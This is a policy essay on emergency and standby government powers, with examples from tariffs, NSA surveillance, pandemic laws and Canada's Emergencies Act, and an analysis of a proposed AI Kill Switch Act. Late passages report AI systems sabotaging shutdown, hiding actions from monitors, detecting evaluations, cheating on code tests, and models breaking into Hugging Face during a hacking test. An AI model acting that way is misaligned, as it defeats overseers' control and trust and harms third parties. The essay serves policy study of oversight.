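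Diamond's main example is the "National Energy Emergency" that Trump declared on his first day in office in January 2025, on the grounds that the country produced too little energy. Federal agencies used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews, while the administration was obstructing wind farms. This contradiction is better evidence of misuse than Diamond's other finding, that Trump is on course to issue six and a half times as many emergency orders as in an average presidential term this century, excluding those under the sanctions law. The data cover only orders that contain the word "emergency" or "emergencies", so they partly measure how often a president uses the word.

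### Tariffs under a sanctions law

Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 1977 to limit the economic powers that presidents could use in an emergency. The powers it left were still general, and Congress couldn't foresee who would later hold them. No president used the act for tariffs until February 2025, when Trump announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, citing illegal drugs. In April he extended them to almost every other trading partner, citing the trade deficit.

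The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that the court eventually stopped the president, ruling six to three on 20 February 2026 that the act's power to "regulate" imports doesn't include taxing them. The majority relied heavily on the wording, since "regulate" is one of nine things the act lets a president do, and none of the other eight, such as blocking or prohibiting imports, raises money. A law that lists specific powers, as this one does, gives judges limits they can enforce.

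However, the ruling came more than a year after the tariffs were first announced. Lower courts had found the tariffs illegal but suspended their decisions during the appeal. By the time of the ruling, the government had collected more than $130 billion, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, and within hours of losing it imposed replacement tariffs under a different law. A similar delay could do more lasting harm if officials wrongly closed a laboratory, because a government can refund tariffs but the laboratory might not reopen after a year.

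The court also left the emergency itself in place. Ilya Somin, a law professor who helped bring one of the cases, complains in *The Supreme Court Spurns a Presidential Power Grab* (2026) that the court sidestepped the president's claims to sweeping emergency powers. Government lawyers had argued that the law limited tariffs to urgent threats but that no court could examine whether a threat existed. The Preamble reports that one appeal judge replied, "If they're not reviewable, how are they limits?" The president renewed the emergency over the trade deficit in March 2026.

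A bipartisan bill would reverse the default by ending each emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. A House committee approved it unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports a similar November proposal by Somin and Joshua Braver that adds closer judicial review. Like a vote to end an emergency, any such bill can be vetoed by the president whose power it would reduce.

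### Evidence from other countries

In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) calls emergency rule a hallmark of authoritarian regimes. She notes that many constitutions let a head of state suspend rights, while an American president's emergency powers come mainly from Congress. The United States may therefore be a poor guide to how emergency powers are used elsewhere.

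The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt find that nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and that at least 137 countries were under a state of emergency at some point between 1985 and 2014. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), they found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in a natural disaster of a given severity, and that the effect was stronger where an emergency was easier to declare. They had not expected this, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for increasing their power.

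This result is suggestive, but it is a correlation. A country that gives its ruler sweeping powers may also have badly built houses and poor hospitals, and a statistical study can adjust only for measured differences. Earthquake deaths are also an indirect measure of misuse.

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the usual chance were 4 per cent a year, for example, it would rise to 7 per cent. Some of this link may arise because democracies already in trouble have more reason to declare an emergency.

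### What a successor inherits

Friedrich Ebert, the first president of Germany's Weimar Republic, used the emergency article of its constitution more than a hundred times, often to defend the republic against armed revolts. On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire at the Reichstag, President Hindenburg used the same article to suspend civil liberties for Hitler's new government. The decree stayed in force until 1945.

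A government's successor can inherit its data as easily as its powers. Before the Second World War, Dutch officials kept an unusually complete population register that recorded people's religion. They had no plan to persecute anybody, but the German occupiers used the register to find Jews. About three-quarters of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands were murdered, compared with about a quarter of those in France. Historians disagree about how much of the difference the register explains, because the two occupations also differed in other ways.

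These cases were chosen because they are extreme, so they don't show how often successors abuse what they inherit. They do show that good behaviour by the first holder offers little protection. The Dutch could have burned the register before the Germans arrived, but no democratic government plans for its own overthrow, and a register is most complete when people trust the government that keeps it.

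### The telephone records programme

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of a large share of American telephone calls, at first on presidential authority alone and from 2006 under court orders. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts could start a search only from a number they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. They could then look up every number it had been in contact with, those numbers' contacts, and the contacts of those contacts.

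The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, calculated that if each number had 75 new contacts, a single search could bring in records involving more than 420,000 numbers (75³).

In its January 2014 report, the board identified no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect only once. He was a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a militant group in Somalia, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. Officials argued that searches that found nothing were also useful, because they could suggest that a foreign plot had no American accomplices. The board accepted that this had some value, but three of its five members thought the programme lacked a valid legal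 basis and should end. The other two disagreed about the law.

In 2009 the court that supervised the programme learned that the NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the required standard of suspicion. Deliberate snooping by individuals seems to have been much rarer. The NSA's inspector general knew of 12 confirmed cases in the decade before 2013 across all the agency's surveillance, several of them involving staff who had looked up their partners. Other cases may have gone undetected, but audits are probably better at stopping individual employees than at stopping an organisation that has misread its own authority.

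Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Under the new system, telephone companies kept the records and the NSA asked them for those connected to a suspect. The oversight board later found that this system cost about $100 million between 2015 and 2019 and gave the FBI information it didn't already have on only two occasions. One led to an investigation, and the other was dropped after further checks. In 2018 the NSA had to delete three years of records because the companies had sent it some it had no right to receive. It shut the programme down in early 2019, and the legal authority lapsed the following year.

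The episode is relevant to both the expected benefit and the risk of a surveillance system. In the earlier illustrative calculation, building early greatly improved the chance of preventing a catastrophe. The government ran the telephone programme for years on a similar belief, which nobody outside government could test because the programme was secret.

### Searches on Americans

The evidence of usefulness is stronger for Section 702, a surveillance power that Congress created in 2008. It lets the NSA collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. The oversight board has repeatedly found it valuable. But the collection includes messages that these foreigners exchange with Americans, and the FBI can search part of it using an American's name or e-mail address.

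A court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 FBI searches that had broken the rules. Agents had looked up people arrested at racial justice protests in 2020, and one had run a batch search on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. This misuse required no new law or change of government, because the data had already been collected and were easy to search.

The FBI then made it harder to search section 702 data using Americans' details. Agents had to opt in to searching the data, which the software had previously included by default, and they needed a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. According to the US intelligence director's office, searches using Americans' details fell from almost 3 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023 and about 5,500 in 2024. The fall overstates the improvement, because nearly 2 million of the 2021 searches came from a single hacking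 investigation. Even so, changing the software's default setting appears to have achieved more than years of telling agents to be careful.

In April 2024, a proposal to require a warrant for these searches failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Congress extended section 702 for only two years, to April 2026, which forced another debate. However, the law let collection that the court had already approved continue past that deadline until the approval ran out, up to a year later.

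### Contact tracing and the police

Function creep is easiest to see when a government has made a clear promise. In March 2020 Singapore launched TraceTogether, an app that used Bluetooth to record which users had been near one another. That June the minister responsible, Vivian Balakrishnan, said the data were only for contact tracing. By the end of the year, more than 70 per cent of residents had the app or a small token that did the same job, partly because they would soon need one to enter many public places.

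In January 2021 another minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Balakrishnan said he had not thought of the criminal procedure law when he gave his assurance. The police had already used the power once, in a murder case. After public complaints, parliament passed a law that limited police access to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime, such as murder and terrorism. The government ended routine use of TraceTogether in 2023 and said it had deleted the data, except the data in the murder case.

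This was a mild case of function creep, and the government corrected it within weeks. But it did not require anyone to act in bad faith, because an old law gave the police a general right to demand evidence, and that right automatically covered any new database.

Requiring two keyholders did not prevent misuse of Germany's privately run Luca app, which recorded restaurant visits in encrypted form. Only a health office and the restaurant together could unlock a visitor's details. In November 2021 a man died after a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz, and the police wanted witnesses. The health office entered a fake infection, the restaurant consented, and the police received the details of 21 people. Prosecutors later admitted that they had no legal basis for this. The cryptography worked as designed, but both keyholders were inclined to help the police.

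Germany's official Covid-19 warning app kept contact records on people's phones, so there was no central store for the police to request. This also gave health officials less information about how the virus was spreading.

### Doors built for the police

*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by fifteen computer security experts including Harold Abelson and Ronald Rivest, explains how outsiders could exploit surveillance systems. Some officials wanted companies to build a way for the police to read encrypted messages, and the paper gives three technical reasons against this. First, secure systems now use temporary keys and throw them away so that a thief who steals one can't read old messages, but police access would mean keeping keys or copies. Second, the extra features would make software more complicated, and complicated software has more flaws. Third, whoever held the keys would become a target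 for every capable spy agency.

From around the time of the Athens Olympics in 2004 until March 2005, somebody listened to more than a hundred mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including the prime minister's. The company's telephone exchanges contained software for legal wiretaps, which had arrived with an upgrade. Vodafone had not bought the separate system for managing wiretaps, so it was neither using the feature nor monitoring it. The intruders secretly installed a program that switched the feature on, and the company found out only after a fault in delivering text messages led to an investigation. The case is unusually awkward for supporters of standby capacity because the abuse was harder to notice when the company wasn't using the feature.

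The second example is much larger. In the autumn of 2024, American officials confirmed that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several US telephone companies. A 1994 law requires these companies to be able to carry out wiretaps. The hackers stole customers' call records, intercepted some communications of people in politics and government, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. Beijing could use that information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. Soon afterwards, American officials advised people to use encrypted messaging apps, although the FBI had complained about such apps for years.

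The wiretap systems did not cause all of this. The hackers used ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, and telephone companies keep call records for billing even when the police don't need them. The two cases also can't be used to estimate how often such intrusions succeed, because nobody has published a list of the wiretap systems that intruders tried and failed to enter.

However, the risk accumulates over time. If the chance of a serious break-in were 2 per cent each year, an invented figure, a system that stayed on standby for thirty years would have a 45 per cent chance of suffering at least one. An intruder who broke into a mechanism that could only switch off AI chips could cause great damage but would learn few secrets, whereas one who broke into the High-tech Panopticon could watch everybody.

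### People who know they may be watched

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents about NSA surveillance that Edward Snowden had leaked. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared monthly page views before and after the leaks for 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects that might worry a reader who feared being watched, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. Views fell by nearly 30 per cent. They had been rising before June 2013 and tended to decline afterwards.

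Penney compared these articles with others on less sensitive subjects, whose readership did not fall in the same way. A general decline in Wikipedia reading is therefore an unlikely explanation, but others remain possible. Interest in terrorism depends on the news, for example, and the Boston Marathon bombing that April had sent people to some of the same pages shortly before the leaks. The data also don't identify individual readers, so a drop could include people who read the same facts elsewhere.

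The NSA was carrying out much the same surveillance in May 2013 as in July, so readers were reacting to learning about it. A completely secret system would therefore deter nobody from reading, but it would also have no public oversight. A government that openly builds a control system and explains its safeguards may deter more people from reading than one that hides it.

Later studies look at longer and harsher surveillance. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring East German counties on either side of district borders. These counties had similar histories but different numbers of secret police informers. After reunification, people in the more heavily spied-on counties trusted others less and had lower incomes and higher unemployment. This design is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison,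 although the districts may also have differed in other policies. In 2024 Daragh Murray and colleagues published interviews with activists, journalists and others in Uganda and Zimbabwe, who described censoring themselves and avoiding people they needed to meet. Interviews help explain how surveillance changes behaviour, but they can't measure how common these changes are.

None of these studies examines a system that a government built and left switched off. The East German informers were active every day, and people in Uganda and Zimbabwe had reason to expect arrest. A reserve power over DNA machines or data centres would probably have very little effect on ordinary conversation, but compulsory cameras in every home might have a large one even if nobody had ever turned them on, because residents would have only the government's word that the cameras were off.

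### Pandemic powers that lapsed

Many governments gave up the new powers they took during the pandemic, even though it gave them a strong pretext to keep them. Finland started using its emergency law in March 2020 and stopped in June. Portugal's constitution allows a state of emergency for only 15 days at a time, and each renewal needs parliament's consent. The longest run of renewals ended in April 2021, after nearly six months.

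Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 expired in March 2022, two years after it passed, as the act required. Ministers had dropped some of them earlier. Officials misused the act while it was in force. In May 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed its first 44 cases under the act and found that the police had brought every charge wrongly. Britain's lockdowns relied mostly on a 1984 public health law that is still in force, so the expiry of the newer act removed less power than it appeared to.

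In April 2023, President Biden signed a resolution ending the United States' Covid emergency a month earlier than he had planned. By then his administration had cited the emergency to justify cancelling more than $400 billion of student loans, a plan the Supreme Court blocked that June.

In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no end date. The government gave up that power after about three months, but it later declared further emergencies over the virus. In May 2022 it declared another over the war in Ukraine, within a day of parliament changing the constitution to allow this. An expiry date offers little protection when the same majority can declare a new emergency.

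### Canada's nine days

Canada has used emergency powers at home under two laws. In October 1970, after separatists in Quebec kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister, the government invoked the War Measures Act of 1914. Police arrested nearly 500 people without warrants, and prosecutors never charged most of them. Parliament replaced the law in 1988 with the Emergencies Act, which includes the compensation and the short renewal periods that Ackerman admires. It also requires votes in both houses of parliament, and a public inquiry after every use.

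The government first used the new act on 14 February 2022. Lorry drivers and other protesters against Covid rules had blocked the centre of Ottawa for more than two weeks, and others had closed border crossings. The powers let the police ban gatherings in certain places and require tow-truck companies to help them, and let banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. Banks froze roughly 280. The House of Commons approved the emergency on 21 February, and the government revoked it on 23 February, after nine days, while the Senate was still debating.

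The inquiry, led by the judge Paul Rouleau, took evidence from the prime minister and obtained confidential cabinet papers. In February 2023 it concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal test, though Rouleau wrote that reasonable people could disagree. In January 2024 the Federal Court ruled that the government's decision had been unreasonable and that parts of the measures had violated rights to free expression and protection from unreasonable searches. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in January 2026.

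Even in the best-documented case of restraint, the courts found that the government had acted illegally. The Emergencies Act takes its definition of a security threat from the law on Canada's intelligence service, and the service itself assessed that the protests did not meet that definition. The government read the definition more broadly when applying it under the Emergencies Act. It stretched the conditions for using emergency powers, much as happened with the American tariffs, but the people affected got their accounts back within days, and the government had to explain itself in public.

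### What the better cases had in common

The time between renewals matters less than who has to agree to them.

| Power | What it took to continue | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| US emergencies under the sanctions law | A yearly notice from the president | Often nearly a decade |
| US bulk telephone records | A secret court order about every 90 days | Nine years |
| UK Coronavirus Act | A Commons vote every six months, with expiry after two years | Two years for most temporary powers |
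| Portugal's pandemic emergency | Parliament's consent every 15 days | Nearly six months at the longest stretch |
| Canada's Emergencies Act | Votes in both houses, with expiry after 30 days | Nine days |

The telephone programme came up for renewal about twice as often as the Coronavirus Act, but the judges heard only the government's side, and the people whose records were collected didn't know enough to object. In Canada, Portugal and Britain, opponents could see the measures and argue against them before a public vote. Canada also had to hold an inquiry, whether or not the government wanted one. When misuse reached the courts, a specific list of powers helped the judges, as in the tariff case.

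When Canada's emergency ended, the banks unfroze the accounts and the tow trucks left. But a database stays useful to its holder after the reason for creating it has gone, so its design has to include deletion.

These features may not deserve all the credit. Lockdowns and roadblocks are unpopular and expensive, so politicians wanted to end them, and the danger itself receded. The targets of surveillance notice no harm from it on an ordinary day. A halt to AI training would resemble a lockdown, because it would hurt large companies that have the lawyers to fight it. Continuous monitoring of what people do with common materials would be more like the collection of telephone records, because nobody would be losing money every week and demanding that it stop.

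### Why none of this measures the risk of permanent dictatorship

In the illustrative calculation, the case for building control capacity early reversed if that capacity raised the annual chance of a lasting dictatorship or similar abuse by more than about 0.11 percentage points. No historical record is long enough to rule out a risk that small. The United States has had the National Emergencies Act for fifty years without becoming a dictatorship. If each year carried the same independent risk, that record would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a risk above about 6 per cent a year. Ruling out a risk above 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years without a dictatorship.

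Sixty democracies over fifty years would supply 3,000 country-years, but some of those democracies collapsed, and researchers would have to separate the collapses that emergency powers caused from those that would have happened anyway. The countries and their emergency powers also differ so much that it makes little sense to treat them as repeated trials of one system.

Past dictatorships also ended. Indira Gandhi declared an emergency in India in 1975, jailed tens of thousands of opponents and censored the press, then called an election in 1977 and lost. Foreign armies ended Hitler's dictatorship. History has no example of a dictator with automated security forces, who might not need the soldiers and officials who have deserted other dictators, or of a world government, which would face no foreign armies.

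The known cases are also a biased sample, because in each one some check survived the misuse. We know about the telephone records because a contractor leaked documents and an independent board could publish its findings, and about Canada because a judge could demand cabinet papers. A control system that destroyed all such checks would be missing from the sample, because no inquiry would report on it.

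## Who would decide to use the option, and would they act in time?

Standby powers can be overused, as when American presidents kept states of emergency going for decades and stretched a sanctions law to cover tariffs. They can also fail because nobody uses them in time. The people who hold them may not notice the danger, or may argue about it until an order to stop would no longer work.

### Two ways to get the timing wrong

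A trigger can fire when there is no danger, or fail to fire until it is too late. Making it more sensitive reduces late responses but produces more false alarms. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, c the cost of a needless stop and h the harm from failing to stop a real danger. Stopping is the better choice on average when

p·h > (1 − p)·c, or p > c / (c + h).

If the catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as a needless stop, an authority should act on any probability above 1 per cent.

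An authority that followed this rule would usually be wrong when it acted. Suppose, as an invented example, that it examines 100 alarming reports in a decade and two of them describe real dangers. A trigger that catches 90 per cent of real dangers and fires on 10 per cent of the other reports would produce about two justified stops and ten needless ones. That result is acceptable under the formula, but voters might abolish the power after five false alarms.

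Something like this happened in Britain. In 2003 the government went to war over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. In August 2013, eight days after the sarin attack near Damascus, the House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against military action, although the intelligence services thought the Syrian government was very probably responsible. David Cameron, the prime minister, admitted in the debate that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion.

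Waiting for better evidence reduces false alarms but uses up lead time, which Bostrom thinks may be very short. Making the first stop brief and less disruptive helps more, because it lowers c. This is why a quorum that starts small and rises with the length of the stop is attractive.

### Thresholds, experts and votes

Laws can tie a power to a measured threshold, a finding by experts or a political vote.

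Famine relief shows that a precise threshold can still trigger action late. Agencies that monitor hunger declare a famine only when at least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food, 30 per cent of children are acutely malnourished, and two people in every 10,000 die each day. Because the criteria include a death rate, agencies can't declare a famine until people are already dying. The UN declared one in Somalia on 20 July 2011, although forecasters had been issuing warnings since 2010. A later study estimated that about 258,000 people died in the crisis, roughly half of them before the declaration.

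For AI, the usual proposal is to measure dangerous capabilities instead of damage. A company would have to stop strengthening a model that crossed a line, such as great skill at hacking, until it could show that the model was under control. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez likes this idea but points out that a model that fails the test already exists, so somebody could steal it. The tests are also unreliable. She reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, so its good behaviour in tests may not reflect how it acts elsewhere. A limit on computing power would act earlier, but it weakens as algorithms improve.

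Experts can weigh evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the rule, but they may not reach a conclusion. From August to October 2026, staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. The study bears directly on Anthropic's own proposed trigger, recursive self-improvement. METR's staff had unprecedented access to internal data, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's report, but researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to fit the evidence together. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

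| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness | How somebody could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured threshold | Everyone knows in advance what will set it off | It may measure the wrong thing or go out of date | Stay just below the line |
| Expert finding | It can take account of surprises | Outsiders often can't check the reasoning | Withhold evidence or choose friendly experts |
| Political vote | Voters can punish those who decide badly | It may come late and depend on the public mood | Exaggerate or hide the danger |

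A threshold is probably the best way to start a short stop, because it is quick. Experts could then examine the case, and legislators could vote on any longer stop.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), now before Congress, would create a standby power over AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July.

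| Part | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices |
| Companies covered | Those that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| Standing duty | To be able to stop the system answering, cut off users, or shut it down |
| Reporting | Within 15 days of learning of a covered incident |
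| Who gives orders | The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Review | A request to the secretary within 48 hours, or to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |

As Anadolu explains, the company itself would carry out the order, and officials would check that it had done so. The order must be proportionate, so the secretary might begin by telling the company to slow a model or disable one capability. The company can ask the secretary to reconsider but must obey in the meantime, and the request fails if the secretary doesn't reply within five days.

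The secretary can give an order only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The other kinds require no damage and include sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding an action from a monitoring system, and pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend.

The condition about damage would be met late, while the one about unintended goals might be met constantly. A programming assistant that cheats on a test of its code instead of fixing the fault is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, so a secretary who wanted a pretext could probably find one most weeks. The main protection would then be the proportionality requirement, which judges would have to interpret afterwards.

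The bill also sets no end date for an order. Under Ackerman's ladder, an emergency power lapses unless legislators renew it, but here a shutdown would continue until the secretary or a court lifted it. The fines may not guarantee that companies obey. A company that made $20 billion a year from a model would give up about $55 million a day by shutting it down, so until the attorney general obtained a court order, defying the shutdown could cost less than complying.

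PolicyRisk (2026) lists eleven cosponsors for Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill as of 5 October, two of them Republicans. The bill was still with the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it, but Lieu will then hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, who will control the chamber.

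### Would it have stopped the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more advanced system that OpenAI had not released.

The bill would probably not have applied, because it covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. A government lawyer could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's live systems were not a controlled environment. But OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the breach was still part of "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

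The model was also unreleased, which is a separate problem. The bill covers companies that sell access to a system and earned money from it the year before, and nobody outside OpenAI was paying for this one. Read literally, the bill would exempt even a newly released model until the following January. The government could fix this without Congress, because the bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. It couldn't change the definition of an incident, so removing the exemption for testing would require an act of Congress.

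An order might also have come too late. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July. A 15-day deadline would have given it until 4 August to tell the government. The rival FRONTIER Act fits this breach better because it sets a 72-hour deadline and covers models in internal use, although its purpose is reporting rather than shutdown.

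The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also presents the bill as a response to events in June, when the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against two Anthropic models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the case began when Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. Finding a weakness is not one of the incidents the bill lists, so the secretary would probably have had to wait until someone exploited it with serious results.

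### The sponsors and their critics

Lieu and Moran have a good general argument, because no law now requires a company to be able to shut down its own model, and a published procedure with a right of appeal is better than an improvised order. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast. He expects developers who can stop their systems to win customers.

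In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says he thinks it very unlikely that officials could use the power fast enough to stop a cyberattack. The dates of the Hugging Face attack support him. He also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer. That risk is real with detailed safety standards but smaller with this bill, because a company that has installed a shutdown mechanism still has strong reasons to prevent accidents.

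His most serious objection is that the power could be abused. People use AI models to find and publish information, so a power to switch one off is partly a power over speech. Similar fears helped to defeat a proposal for an "internet kill switch" in 2010. The list of incidents would help judges to restrain a secretary who shut down a model for political reasons, but the loose wording about unintended goals would make that harder.

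Thierer adds that the law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. A brief order against one model would hardly affect competition with China, though a general slowdown might. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American advances. The estimate relies on scarce evidence about distillation, but it supports Lifland and colleagues' argument that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

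### An order to slow down has to say what slows

The bill deals with something officials can observe, namely whether a model is answering questions. A broader power to slow AI down would be harder to use. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued in November 2026 that slowing AI has no agreed operational meaning. ChinaTalk also concludes that nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like. It doesn't count delaying a model's release as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company.

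On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks while continuing smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Hours later, OpenAI's leaders instead proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI system could become. An inspector could check whether a large training run had started, but there is no agreed scale for measuring intelligence above the human level. In *ModelTalk* (Lambert, Sun and Schneider), Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier of AI, though he still prefers the idea of pacing to a pause.

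This vagueness helps people gather signatures for a letter such as *Pacing the Frontier*. It would be harmful in an emergency, because a company told to "slow down" could cut one activity, expand another and claim to have obeyed. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by writing the possible orders in advance, for example "start no training run above 10²⁶ operations for 60 days".

### How quickly international bodies have acted

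The director-general of the World Health Organization can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under the International Health Regulations, after hearing from a committee of experts. The organization has used this trigger several times.

In April 2009 the WHO declared an international health emergency over a new strain of influenza within days of the first reports. The strain proved milder than people had feared, and critics accused the organisation of exaggerating. In 2014 it announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March but did not declare an emergency until 8 August, 138 days later, by which time more than 900 people had died. The criticism of 2009 may have made officials more cautious, though they also worried about damaging trade and offending the governments concerned.

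With COVID-19 the WHO was faster. It learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The committee met on 22 and 23 January but was divided. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were about a hundred known cases outside China. In 2021 an independent panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the conditions by 22 January, so the committee's disagreement delayed the declaration by about eight days.

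The panel was much more critical of what governments did next. It called February 2020 a lost month because many countries waited to see what would happen. Many reacted only after 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, which had no legal effect. The earlier emergency declaration had carried only advice, which governments were free to ignore.

Letting one person decide prevents deadlock. In July 2022 the WHO's emergency committee on mpox voted nine to six against declaring an international health emergency, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway.

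Reforms since then have improved the warning more than the response. Member states amended the regulations to add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", from September 2025, but the WHO's recommendations remain voluntary. A separate pandemic agreement, adopted in May 2025, expressly denies the organisation any power to order lockdowns or travel bans. The United States rejected the amendments and left the WHO in January 2026.

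The UN Security Council has binding powers and can use them quickly when no permanent member objects. When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the Council condemned the invasion the same day, imposed sanctions four days later, and authorised force on 29 November.

The UN Security Council is close to useless against a permanent member or its ally. In October 2017 a joint team from the UN and the chemical weapons inspectorate blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. The following June, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted by 82 to 24 to let its own inspectors identify attackers. They could do this because no member has a veto there. The snapback clause in the Iran deal was another way to get around the veto.

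The states most likely to develop a dangerous technology first include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, each of which can veto action. A trigger for AI or advanced biology that needs the Council's approval would therefore fail in many of the most important cases.

### What would make central control legitimate

An authority that can act quickly still needs people to accept its orders. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2006) propose a test of legitimacy in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. They argue that the consent of states is not enough, because many governments do not represent their people and weak countries often have little choice but to agree. A vote of the world's population isn't feasible.

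They ask instead whether an institution has the continuing consent of democratic states, avoids serious human rights violations, brings benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and keeps its own promises. Outsiders also need enough information to check its conduct and argue for different rules. An institution can meet these standards without being perfectly just.

Standby capacity cannot easily meet the requirement about benefits, because an unused power has no results to show. It can meet the other requirements more easily if its holders publish the rules and invite outside inspection.

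The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides states into five permitted nuclear powers and everyone else, which Indian officials have called "nuclear apartheid". Buchanan and Keohane's standards allow an institution to have unequal rules and still be legitimate. Most democracies have joined the treaty and stayed, and non-nuclear states benefit when their neighbours have no nuclear weapons.

The treaty has done much worse at getting states to keep their promises. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the five recognised nuclear powers must conclude the disarmament talks they had promised. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the 1980s to around 12,000, but the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their export rules, rewarding a country that had built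 bombs outside the treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has joined it.

This resentment makes detection harder. Brazil has long refused to sign the Additional Protocol, which would give inspectors wider access, partly, it says, because the nuclear powers have not disarmed. An agreement that let today's leading AI countries keep their most advanced systems while others stopped would invite the same complaint, particularly if those countries set no date for giving up their advantage.

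In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that a small, unrepresentative group of scholars has defined what counts as an existential risk, built its own values into the definition, and then recommended remedies that would affect everybody. Bostrom's threshold for devastation illustrates their point, because he based it on his own view of when reasonable people would accept surveillance, without asking people for theirs.

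The criticism applies even if the experts are right about the dangers. A virologist knows more than a randomly chosen voter about how a virus spreads, but has no special authority on how much surveillance a given risk justifies, because that is a question about values. The same problem is appearing in AI, where Lambert and his co-hosts talk of METR's "monopoly on trust".

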